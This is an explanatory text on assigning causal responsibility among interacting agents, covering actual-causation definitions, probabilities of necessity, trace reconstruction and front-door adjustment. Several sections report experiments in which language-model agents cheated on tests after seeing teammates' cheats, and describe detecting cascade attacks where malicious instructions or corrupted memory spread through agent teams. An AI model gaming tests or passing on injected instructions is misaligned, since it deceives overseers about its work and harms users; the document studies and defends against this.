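3. Solve the equations again. B still cuts if it ignores A, but holds if it was copying.

This is the *but-for test*, which courts also use: A's cut caused B's cut if, but for A's cut, B would not have cut.

The but-for test fails when an outcome had more causes than were necessary, because removing any one of them would not have changed the outcome. It also fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people would say her throw broke it.

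### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's simpler 2015 version is known as the modified definition. Under it, a set of events X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold:

1. The events and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the events removes the outcome, if necessary with some other variables frozen at their actual values. That is, there is a different setting x′ and a set of other variables W, with actual values w, such that the outcome does not occur when X = x′ and W = w.
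3. No smaller set suffices. If one drops any of the events from X, the remaining ones no longer meet the first two conditions.

When nothing needs freezing, the second condition is the but-for test, so any but-for cause consisting of a single event is also an actual cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, one agent's false entry combined with another agent's unrelated post would count as a cause of a corrupted database.

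The 2005 version lets the analyst set the variables in W to values they never had, such as by imagining that another seller stayed out of the market. Because this could make almost anything count as a cause, the definition adds a sufficiency requirement. With X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur under the imagined values, even if the analyst undoes any of the imagined changes or holds any of the other variables at their actual values. The modified definition doesn't need this requirement because it keeps the variables in W at their actual values.

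The two versions disagree about unnecessary precautions. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in unpoisoned coffee, and the drinker survives. Under the 2005 version, the antidote caused the survival, since it would have made a difference if someone had poisoned the coffee. Under the modified definition, the antidote alone is not a cause, although the antidote and the absence of poison together are. Halpern proves that any event that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older versions, so the modified definition is the strictest of the three.

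### Three sellers and a broken price

Suppose the price in a thinly traded market falls sharply if at least two of three agents sell one unit each. All three sell, and the price falls.

| Change | Units sold | Does the price break? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes |
| One agent holds | 2 | Yes |
| Two agents hold | 1 | No |

No single sale is a but-for cause, even with the other agents' actions held fixed, because their two sales would still have lowered the price. Any two sales together are a cause, because the price would have held without the pair but would still have fallen if only one of them had been removed. Each sale is therefore part of a cause. Under the 2005 version, each sale is a cause by itself, because the analyst may suppose that one of the other agents did not sell, and both remaining sales are then necessary for the fall.

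Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. An action's degree of responsibility is

```
1 / (k + 1)
```

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action. In the market, one other agent would have to hold, so k is 1 and each seller's responsibility is 1/2. By the same formula, each voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1/6 for an 11–0 victory and 1 for a 6–5 victory. If 100 agents had each sold a unit when two sales were enough, each would have a responsibility of only 1/99.

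The three sellers' degrees add up to 3/2, so these numbers are not shares of a total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they are not probabilities either.

The definitions diverge more when agents sell different amounts. Halpern has an example about two companies that pollute a river, which works equally well for sellers. Suppose A sells 100 units and B sells 60:

| Units needed to break the price | Causes, modified definition | Causes, 2005 version |
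|---|---|---|
| 120 | A's sale and B's sale, each alone | The same |
| 80 | A's sale | A's sale, and also B's if A could have sold, say, 50 |
| 50 | The two sales together | A's sale and B's sale, each alone |

In the middle row, whether B's sale is a cause under the 2005 version depends on an order that A never placed.

### A false entry with a backup

Now suppose agent A writes a false entry into a shared database. Agent B had made the same mistake and would have written the same entry moments later, but it found the entry already there. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. A model of it needs to include whose write took effect:

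```
A's write lands   = 1 if A writes
B's write lands   = 1 if B is ready to write and A's write has not landed
the entry exists  = 1 if either write lands
```

| Situation | A's write lands | B's write lands | False entry exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| A does not write | No | Yes | Yes |
| A does not write, and B's write stays frozen as "not landed" | No | No | No |
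| B is not ready | Yes | No | Yes |

A's write fails the but-for test, because B would have written the false entry if A had not. But the modified definition lets the analyst hold fixed the fact that B's write did not go through, and the false entry then depends on A's write. The same method does not make B a cause, because A's write went through regardless of what B was ready to do, so A's write is the only cause.

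Without the two "lands" variables, A and B would be indistinguishable in the model, and the definition would count A's write and B's readiness together as the cause. A state history can supply the missing detail if it has a column for who made each change.

The investigator can identify A's write as a cause without knowing whether B was really ready. If B wasn't, the write is an ordinary but-for cause, and if B was, the write still counts as a cause under freezing. B's readiness does matter for prevention, because blocking A would have kept the database correct only if B wasn't ready.

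### Agents that act in sequence

Most incidents involve many actions by agents that each see only part of what is happening. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adapts the definition of actual causation to this setting. In such a process, the agents' actions change the state of an environment, and each agent observes that state incompletely. An agent's *information state* contains everything its decision rule takes into account, such as the last ten prices it read. The decision rule, or policy, gives the probability of each action in each information state.

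They turn this into a structural model by writing every step as a fixed function with random noise as one of its inputs:

```
state        = function of (previous state, previous actions, noise)
observation  = function of (state, noise)
information  = function of (previous information, own last action, observation, noise)
action       = function of (information, noise)
```

The context is the full list of noise values. An analyst who knows it can change one action and replay everything that follows with the same noise.

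They then give two examples in which familiar tests fail. In one, an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity, and would have poisoned it at the second if it were still clean. Saving the victim would require changing what the assassin does both times, so the but-for test makes the first poisoning and the *absence* of a second one joint causes of the death. The modified definition avoids this odd result by holding the assassin's second action fixed, which leaves the first poisoning as the cause.

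The other example counts against the modified definition. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poison in the wine fixed and move the antidote there, the victim survives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. The definition would also unfairly count a monitoring agent's choice as a cause of an attack if the agent could check only one of two accounts and the attacker watched it and used the other.

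Their own definition starts with a smallest set of action changes that would have prevented the outcome. It then compares what each agent in the set knew in the real history and in the changed one. If an agent's information state is the same in both, its action is part of the cause. If it differs, the action is only a *contingency*, a background condition for the verdict. In the first example, the assassin would have seen clean water at the second opportunity, so only the first poisoning is a cause. In the second, changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is not in the set.

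Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. For each hand size from four to eight cards, they simulated 50 games that the team under study failed to win. With six cards each, the team's two players made 12 decisions per game. In most of these games, the modified definition included in causes at least two actions that the new definition treats as contingencies, and the but-for test included at least three. In the most extreme games, correcting such differences changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50 to 112 percentage points, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility.

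These results show that the choice of definition matters, but not which definition is right. The researchers derived their criteria from their own examples and built their definition to satisfy those criteria.

The experiments also show that one outcome can have many causes. In a five-card game where every player matched every prize, the teams drew 0–0. Under the new definition, the draw had nine causes, and there were 19 combinations of a cause and an alternative history that would have led to a win.

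Chockler and Halpern's formula also lets an agent lower its responsibility by preparing more ways to do harm. An assassin who would have tried again has a responsibility of 1/2, while one with no second plan has a responsibility of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting an agent's own contingencies in its favour.

Finding causes can take a lot of computation. To check a single event under the modified definition, an analyst may have to try every set of variables to freeze, about a million sets for 20 variables and a trillion for 40. Halpern proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, found that an exhaustive search of one game of Euchre with ten cards per player could take more than 10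 billion simulated steps. Their search method, which skips any set of changes that contains a smaller one already known to work, needed at most 420,000.

Those figures depend on the analyst knowing the noise. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic hid it, they drew ten contexts consistent with each game and averaged the results. In more than 75% of runs, the largest error in any player's responsibility was at most 0.25, which can still confuse 1/2 with 3/4. They conclude that the exact answer may be unrecoverable even with unlimited computing power, because the same game can fit contexts that imply different degrees of responsibility.

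### The probability of necessity

Even without a model of the agents, an investigator can use experiments to learn something about a single case. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines the *probability of necessity*, PN, as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred. For an agent that saw cheating and then cheated, PN is the probability that it would have stayed honest if it had not seen the cheating.

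Every agent belongs to one of four types:

| Type | After seeing a cheat | Without seeing one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheats | Cheats | Cheats | a |
| Cheats only if exposed | Cheats | Honest | c |
| Cheats only if not exposed | Honest | Cheats | d |
| Never cheats | Honest | Honest | n |

If the experimenter assigns exposure at random, the shares are the same in both groups apart from chance. The experiment then measures two rates:

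```
p1 = a + c    (rate of cheating with exposure)
p0 = a + d    (rate of cheating without exposure)

PN = c / (a + c) = (p1 − a) / p1
```

The share that always cheats, a, is unknown, because nobody sees the same agent both with and without exposure. But a cannot be larger than p0 or p1. It also cannot be smaller than p1 + p0 − 1, because the first three types together make up p1 + p0 − a of all agents, which is at most 1. Putting these limits into the formula for PN gives

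```
max(0, p1 − p0) / p1   ≤   PN   ≤   min(p1, 1 − p0) / p1
```

For 94% against 4%, the lower limit is 0.90/0.94, or 96%. For 70% against 32%, the limits are 0.38/0.70 and 0.68/0.70, or 54% and 97%. These are the results for the main comparisons in Vaid's experiments:

| Comparison | Exposure assigned? | Cheated without exposure | Cheated with exposure | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
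| Live teams, gpt-5.6-luna | No | 4% | 94% | 96% to 100% |
| One planted cheat, gpt-5.6-luna | Yes | 44% | 96% | 54% to 58% |
| One planted cheat, gpt-4.1 | Yes | 9% | 86% | 90% to 100% |
| One planted cheat, gpt-5.6-terra | Yes | 17% | 58% | 71% to 100% |
| New task after an accepted cheat | Yes | 32% | 70% | 54% to 97% |

The 96% in the first row is valid only if exposure in the live teams was effectively random, which is doubtful. When exposure was assigned, the figure for the same model was 54% to 58%. An investigator who relied on the live teams could therefore be nearly certain that a teammate's cheat had made the difference when the chance was only slightly better than even. The range in the second row is narrow because almost every exposed agent cheated, so exposure could have kept few agents honest.

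The limits also don't account for error in the measured rates. The new-task comparison had 84 conversations in each group, so sampling error alone could put its lower limit anywhere from about 36% to 68%.

The lower limit on PN is 1 − p0/p1, so it exceeds 50% whenever exposure more than doubles the rate. Tian and Pearl say that courts have often used a doubling of risk as the threshold for legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl call this threshold conservative because PN can exceed 50% even when the risk less than doubles.

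*Monotonicity* is the assumption that exposure never prevents the outcome, so no agent cheats only if unexposed. Then a equals p0, and PN equals the lower limit: 96% for the live teams, if exposure was as good as random, and 54% for the new task. The assumption is plausible for cheating, but an agent could also recognize a teammate's cheat and report the faulty test instead. It fails for the seller that copies its rival or does the opposite. That seller cuts half the time whether or not its rival does, so the limits are 0% and 100%, and wrongly assuming monotonicity would give a PN of 0%.

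Records of what agents chose to do can narrow the limits further. Tian and Pearl give an invented lawsuit over a drug:

| | Deaths per 1,000 with the drug | Deaths per 1,000 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | 16 | 14 |
| Patients' own choice | 2 | 28 |

The probability of necessity (PN) is 100% when the experiment is combined with data on patients who chose for themselves, although the experiment alone seems to give 2/16, or 12.5%. In a group of 2,000 patients, half of whom chose the drug, the experiment implies that 28 would have died if nobody had taken it. The patients who avoided the drug already account for 28 deaths, so none of those who chose it would have died without it. The drug was therefore necessary for both deaths among its users. An operator could do the same with a randomized experiment and a log of which agents chose to open a shared file.

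The four types assume that each agent's response is fixed in advance, which may not be true of a language model that samples its words at random. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider responses that stay random even when every cause is known. If there are no hidden variables, the unexposed response is a new random draw, and PN is the chance of staying honest without exposure. This gives 96% for the live teams and 68% for the new task. If there are hidden variables, the wider limits apply again, and Watson and Beckers prove that these limits remain valid for random responses. In Vaid's experiments, the programming problem would be a hidden variable if the analyst ignored it, because some problems led to much more cheating than others.

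The probability of necessity is a but-for measure, so it has the same weakness as the but-for test. Agents on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time with one accepted cheat in view and 100% of the time with three. If an agent saw three cheats, removing any one would probably have changed almost nothing, so each cheat's probability of necessity would be close to zero even if the three together made the agent cheat. If any one cheat was enough, and the agent would have stayed honest if it had seen none, each would have a Chockler–Halpern responsibility of 1/3. Tian and Pearl accept that their measures are too crude for events with several stages, where the process between cause and effect also matters.

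### Does the verdict depend on the model?

The main objection to the Halpern–Pearl approach is that an analyst can change the verdict by describing the same events with different variables. In one of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If the model has one variable for the track the train takes, the flip did not cause the arrival, but if the model has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", the flip did cause it. With separate variables, the analyst can undo the flip while holding fixed that the train did not go left, which leaves the train on neither track, so it does not arrive.

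*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes that structural equations alone are not enough to determine actual causation, and adds information about which situations are normal. A train that takes neither track is less normal than what happened, so the analyst may not use that situation to test for causation, and flipping the switch no longer counts as a cause.

But the false-entry example relies on a similar situation, in which B is ready to write, finds no entry and still doesn't write. If that is too abnormal to consider, A's write is no longer a cause under the modified definition. Chockler and Halpern face the same choice with Suzy, whose responsibility for the broken bottle is 1 if the model allows Billy's accurate throw to miss and 1/2 if it doesn't. Considering normality doesn't fix the bodyguard example either, since Triantafyllou and colleagues find that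 it leaves the victim's death without a cause.

Halpern replies that the choice of variables reflects what the investigator cares about. If it matters whether lightning, arson or both started a forest fire, the model should distinguish these possibilities, and it is reasonable for the verdict to change with it. The trace also limits the choice. If a write log contains A's write and none by B, the investigator has good reason to include a variable for whose write landed.

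Where several models remain plausible, the investigator can average over them. Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as expected responsibility, weighted by the probability of each model and context. If A's responsibility is 1 in one model and 1/2 in another, and both are equally likely, A's blame is 3/4. They normally base the probabilities on what the agent believed before it acted, but the same calculation works with an investigator's beliefs afterwards. The calculation makes the disagreement between models explicit, but the investigator still has to choose the probabilities.

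### Missing decision rules

A trace rarely contains the agents' decision rules, which is a more serious problem in practice. In the example of the three sellers, the third agent may have sold only because it saw the first agent sell. If so, the third would have held if the first had held, and the price would not have broken. The first agent's sale is then a but-for cause, with a responsibility of 1 instead of 1/2. The trace contains the same three sales whether or not the third agent was reacting to the first, so the investigator has to know whether one agent influenced another before assigning responsibility for the price.

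Some verdicts need less information. A's false entry is a cause whether or not B was ready, and calculating limits on PN requires experimental data but not the agents' decision rules. Most other questions can't be answered unless someone supplies those rules.

Operators can keep a frozen copy of each model with its prompt and settings, which an investigator can then query about situations that never arose. Saved random seeds help recreate much of the context. With both, the investigator can change one action and rerun what followed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that such a rerun is necessary.

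Two recent tools rerun agents in this way. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, executes all later steps again and counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement leads to success. This can wrongly implicate a step if the later steps are random. If a rerun succeeds 30% of the time regardless of that step, five attempts will produce at least one success 83% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step under the same policy and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts, so its result doesn't depend on a single success.

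Saved random seeds could in principle give a definite answer for one run, but only if the software ties each random number to a particular decision. If an agent draws all its numbers from one sequence, a reply one word longer will shift every later draw, and the rerun will differ for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

The answer can also depend on how the software converts random numbers into choices. Suppose B has a 50% chance of cutting its price whatever A does, and the software picks the first option on a list if the random number is below 0.5. If "cut" always comes first, changing A's move would not have changed B's choice. But if the order of the list depends on A's move, B would have made the opposite choice with the same random number. The two programs produce the same statistics but imply different answers about whether A's move caused B's choice on a given day. For this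 reason, Triantafyllou and colleagues had to choose one family of noise models. An investigator who thinks this detail is too arbitrary to determine responsibility can instead rerun the decision many times with new seeds and report a probability.

A full rerun also requires copies of the environment and every agent that reacted, which companies may not want to share. B's operator can answer the narrower question of whether a different price from A would have changed B's action using only B's frozen model and the exact input B received. The operator changes A's price in that input and reruns the model. An outside investigator who has B's model but no record of its inputs must first work out what B read before acting.

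## Reconstructing missing call records from timing and state histories

Software engineers have long had to work out which input led a program to act. A large web application consists of many small programs called services, and a service may call several others before it replies to a request. A network monitor can record when each message passed, but not which incoming request led to which outgoing call. Engineers usually keep track through *context propagation*, in which each service copies an identifier from the incoming request into every call it makes for that request. If a service drops the identifier, the call record breaks. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found such breaks in 673 of 1,133 services at a large short-video platform.

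### Matching requests by their timing

*TraceWeaver* (Ashok et al., 2024) rebuilds the missing links without identifiers. It needs each request's start time, end time, sender and receiver, as well as a call graph that lists which services each service calls and in what order.

Ashok and colleagues learn the call graph in a test copy of the application. They send one request at a time, so no other request could have caused the calls that follow. They also delay some replies. If delaying service B's reply also delays the call to service C, the application must wait for B before it calls C.

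TraceWeaver then works through the live data for each service:

1. **Rule out impossible matches.** An outgoing call must start after the incoming request arrives, and its reply must come back before the service answers that request. The calls must also follow the known order.
2. **Split the requests into batches.** The system cuts between requests that have no possible calls in common, where it can.
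3. **Estimate the usual delays.** The average delay can be calculated before anything is matched, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.
4. **Score the remaining matches.** A match scores well if its delays are typical. The system keeps the five best for each request.
5. **Choose matches jointly.** It looks for the combination with the highest total score in which no call belongs to two requests.
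6. **Repeat.** The chosen matches give better estimates of the delays, which in turn give better matches.

Suppose requests X and Y reach a service at 0 and 2 milliseconds, and the service makes calls at 5 and 7 milliseconds. The average delay is 6 − 1 = 5 milliseconds, whichever call belongs to which request. If delays follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, X leading to the first call and Y to the second is about 55 times as likely as the reverse. If the two requests were only 0.2 milliseconds apart, and the two calls as well, the ratio would be 1.04, so timing would barely help match calls to requests.

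TraceWeaver was 93% accurate on benchmark applications, compared with 70% for the best earlier method, and between 80% and 99% accurate on production data from Alibaba. The Alibaba data contained only 0.5% of the original requests, which made matching very easy. Ashok and colleagues therefore moved the requests closer together to imitate heavier loads, and accuracy fell as the load rose.

Occasional wrong matches have little effect on averages. Ashok and colleagues simulated a trial of a new recommendation program, in which the operator needed to know which users had received the program's recommendations. With 90% accurate matches, the operator could detect an improvement after sending 2% of traffic to the new program, compared with 20% without any matching.

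An investigator who only wants to know whether one service depends on another does not need the individual matches. In *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing*, Krasnovsky (2026) recovered the dependencies behind seven operations in two applications whose own tracing was turned off. Krasnovsky used these dependencies and a description of what each operation required to predict how often it would succeed if certain components failed, then checked the predictions on the running applications. The predictions were exactly right in 17 of 21 cases, and the largest error was 4.22 percentage points.

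### Later tracing systems

*CrossTrace* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced TraceWeaver's joint optimization with a simpler search that settles the clearest matches first. The new search was 20 to 200 times faster than TraceWeaver and about as accurate. With 250 to 500 simultaneous requests, it matched 98% correctly. With more than 1,000, accuracy was about 90% for one service and 88% for another.

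In about 60% of the errors, a wrong match fitted the usual delays better than the right one, so a better search would not have corrected these errors. Phan and colleagues conclude that their method is close to the limit of what can be inferred from timing.

Other systems add information. *FlowScope* estimates delays for individual methods (the functions inside a service) and reports a 51% improvement in accuracy over earlier systems, including TraceWeaver. DeepTrace also uses the content of messages, and its documentation reports over 95% accuracy with many simultaneous requests.

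A record of which thread handled each message can be even more useful. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor runs as one unit. *Precise Request Tracing and Performance Debugging for Multi-tier Services of Black Boxes* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2010) used thread logs to recover every request path correctly in an application where each thread handled one request at a time. Many modern services interleave requests or pass them between threads, which breaks this method.

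Recent systems rely less on inference to find links between services. CrossTrace and ChainScope (Hong, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) make the operating system add an identifier to network packets. In a test with 100,000 requests to a web server, ChainScope reconstructed every trace, while DeepFlow, which infers the links, reconstructed 21%. Hong and colleagues suspect that DeepFlow misread interleaved requests or missed events under the load.

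But packet headers have little spare room. In a more complex application with 5,000 simultaneous requests, ChainScope lost about 19% of the traces that crossed between machines when it followed every request, and 0.3% when it followed one in a hundred.

### Why agents are harder to match

Several features of web services make this kind of inference possible, and few of them carry over to agents that share a database, a file store or a wiki:

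| Web services | Agents with a shared store |
|---|---|
| Tests reveal the possible paths | Access permissions narrow the paths inside a company, but hardly at all on a public site |
| A service answers only after its own calls finish, so those calls fall within a known interval | An agent can act on an entry days later, or never, and owes no reply |
| Delays are short and fairly regular | Delays depend on the agent's schedule and task |
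| Similar requests recur thousands of times | Price updates recur, but research or writing tasks seldom do |
| A call usually belongs to one request | An action may draw on many entries, and an entry may affect many agents |

The length of the delay matters most. If a service receives 100 requests a second and waits 5 milliseconds before making a call, an average of 0.5 requests arrive during the wait. But if an agent checks a wiki every four hours and other agents make 50 edits an hour, any of 200 new edits could have prompted its next action.

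Even among services, some calls are not triggered by a request. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls that appeared to have no parent request and found that 15.6% had lost their context, while 53.3% did not come from a user's request or were deliberately separate from it. Most of the rest came from configuration problems. An analyst who assigned a request to every call would therefore have invented many links. A call that serves a batch of requests also has no single parent.

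Dang and colleagues find out which calls depend on requests by replaying requests against a running copy of the service and comparing the result with an idle period. Operators could test an agent the same way. If it posts every morning even when nobody else has written anything, those posts are not replies.

Agents that reprice goods automatically most resemble web services, because they react repeatedly to the same few pages. For agents that write text, content may have to provide the evidence that timing can't. Ashok and colleagues suggest looking for common elements in the content of requests, and an unusual number or phrase that passes from one entry to another would serve the same purpose.

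### What a state history reveals at each level of detail

Some state histories contain only the successive states of a store. Others also name the agent that made each change, and a few log reads as well. Suppose agents A, B and C use the same store one morning:

```
09:00   A writes   stock = 55
09:05   C reads    stock
09:10   C writes   order = 20
09:15   B reads    order
09:20   B writes   price = 9
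09:25   B reads    stock
```

What an analyst can conclude about B's new price depends on the record:

| Record | What it shows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| States only | The stock, the order and the price changed, in that order | The stock or the order may have affected the price |
| States and writers | A changed the stock, C the order and B the price | A, C or both may have influenced B |
| States, writers and reads | B had seen the order but not the new stock level | If the agents had no other contact, A could have influenced the price only through C |

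With states alone, the analyst does not know how many agents were involved. Regular timing can suggest which agent made a change, for instance if one agent always writes on the hour. If B's actions are recorded elsewhere, the analyst can also test whether the state of the store helps predict them.

When the state history records which agent made each change, the analyst can extract a series of actions for each agent and calculate transfer entropy between them. This calculation is still subject to the problems of drift and hidden common causes.

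With a log of reads, we can rule out far more influence, because if B never received A's entry, directly or through another agent, the entry did not influence B through the store. The log also contains the input needed to rerun B's decision.

Reads can also provide a comparison group. Suppose A marks suppliers as risky 200 times, and a routine cleanup deletes 100 of the marks before B looks. B cancels its order in 60 of the 100 cases where it saw the mark and in 40 of the 100 where it didn't. If the timing of the cleanups and of B's reads is unrelated to the suppliers, any news that A and B share affects both groups equally. The marks then account for the difference of 20 percentage points, which is nearly three standard errors.

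A read log may still show only that B fetched 500 rows, not which of them B used. An agent with memory can also act on something it read days earlier, so the analyst has to consider every earlier read, not just the latest.

### Front-door adjustment

Logs of reads are rare, but a history that records A's actions, the state of the store and B's actions can sometimes separate influence from a hidden common cause. The method is *front-door adjustment*, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1995. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) gives its three conditions. With S for the state of the store, they are:

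- All of A's influence on B passes through S.
- No hidden cause affects both A and S.
- Any hidden cause that links S and B does so only through A.

A and B may still share a hidden cause. If the conditions hold, the effect of setting A's action is

```
P(b | do(a)) = sum over s of  P(s | a) × [ sum over a' of  P(b | a', s) × P(a') ]
```

*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains the formula as two simpler adjustments chained together. The analyst first measures how A's action changes the state, then how the state changes B's action while A's action is held constant.

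Suppose A and B both receive a private news feed that the analyst cannot see. Each day, A decides whether to flag a supplier in a shared database, and B decides whether to cancel an order. On a random fifth of the days when A flags the supplier, the write fails. On a random fifth of the other days, a third agent flags the supplier by mistake. Over 1,000 days, the record shows:

| A flags | Entry shows a flag | Days | Days on which B cancels |
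|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Yes | No | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| No | Yes | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| No | No | 400 | 80 (20%) |

B cancels on 74% of the days when A flags the supplier and on 26% of the others. This gap of 48 percentage points mixes A's influence with the effect of the news. The adjustment separates them:

1. A's decision to flag raises the chance that the entry shows a flag from 20% to 80%, or by 60 points.
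2. For either decision by A, a visible flag raises the chance that B cancels by 30 points.
3. A's effect on B is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18 points.

The full formula gives the same answer, with a 59% chance of cancellation if someone makes A flag the supplier and 41% if someone prevents it. The other 30 points come from the news. The method works because, once A has decided, only random errors determine what the entry shows, so those errors act like a small experiment on B.

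An outside shock to the entry invalidates the experiment. Suppose the third agent reads the same news and flags suppliers in response. The entry now shows a flag on 10% of days with neither bad news nor a flag from A, 50% of days with only one of them, and 90% of days with both. Bad news comes on half of all days, and A flags the supplier on 80% of those days and 20% of the others. B ignores the entry and cancels on 60% of days with bad news and 10% of days without. A has no influence on B, but the formula gives an effect of 14 percentage points because a visible flag is now a sign of bad news even when A's decision is known. *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding* (2023) notes that a hidden cause that directly affects the mediator violates the assumptions.

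Such shocks are likely in a shared environment, since many agents write to it and many follow the same news. A history that names the writers helps the analyst look for entries that only A can change. But if A is the only writer and its writes never fail, the entry always matches A's decision, and the two middle rows of the table are empty. The formal requirement, given in *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024), is that the data must include cases with and without the treatment for each value of the mediator. Front-door adjustment therefore works best on stores with random technical faults, such as failed writes or stale copies. The same work reports that empirical researchers have rarely used the method.

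The formula also misses influence that bypasses the entry. If B also reads A's public posts, the result covers only A's influence through the database.

### Tracing a fault through a team of agents

An operator that runs a team of agents can log far more than the owner of a shared database can. *CASPIAN* uses such logs to detect *cascade attacks*, in which a malicious instruction or a corrupted memory entry spreads from one agent to others. It draws on records of messages, memory operations, tool use, and technical data such as response times and errors.

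The system begins with a graph of possible links, which connects one agent to another only if the first can affect the second through at least one of these channels. It splits a group message into one event for each agent that can see it, and discards events between agents with no possible link. Each remaining event already records its source and target, so the system has to estimate the strength of a link rather than detect contact.

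For each link, the system uses a fast approximation to conditional transfer entropy. It predicts the target's current activity from a running average of the target's past activity, then measures how closely the unexplained part depends on what the source did. When the pattern of links suggests a cascade, the system identifies the origin as the agent with the strongest total influence on others at the start.

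The researchers tested the system on attacks from two benchmarks, where they knew which agent had received the malicious input. It identified the right origin in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the benchmark and the software that ran the agents. It was less reliable at finding the "bridge" that passed the fault between parts of the team, with 65% to 73% correct. It identified all three of the origin, the bridge and the agent that most amplified the fault in only 33% to 51% of attacks.

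At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the system detected 79% of attacks using all four kinds of record, but only 61% using messages alone.

*CASPIAN* calls its notion of causal influence "operational" because it is based on prediction, given the target's history and the possible links, rather than intervention. According to the paper, conditioning on the target's history reduces false links from shared prompts and common tasks. That is plausible for a fixed prompt, but not for news that reaches both agents and isn't yet in the target's history. The system may then attribute the effect of the news to one agent's message.

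If different companies run the agents, the owner of a database they share could supply only the memory operations. *CASPIAN* reports no results for memory operations alone.
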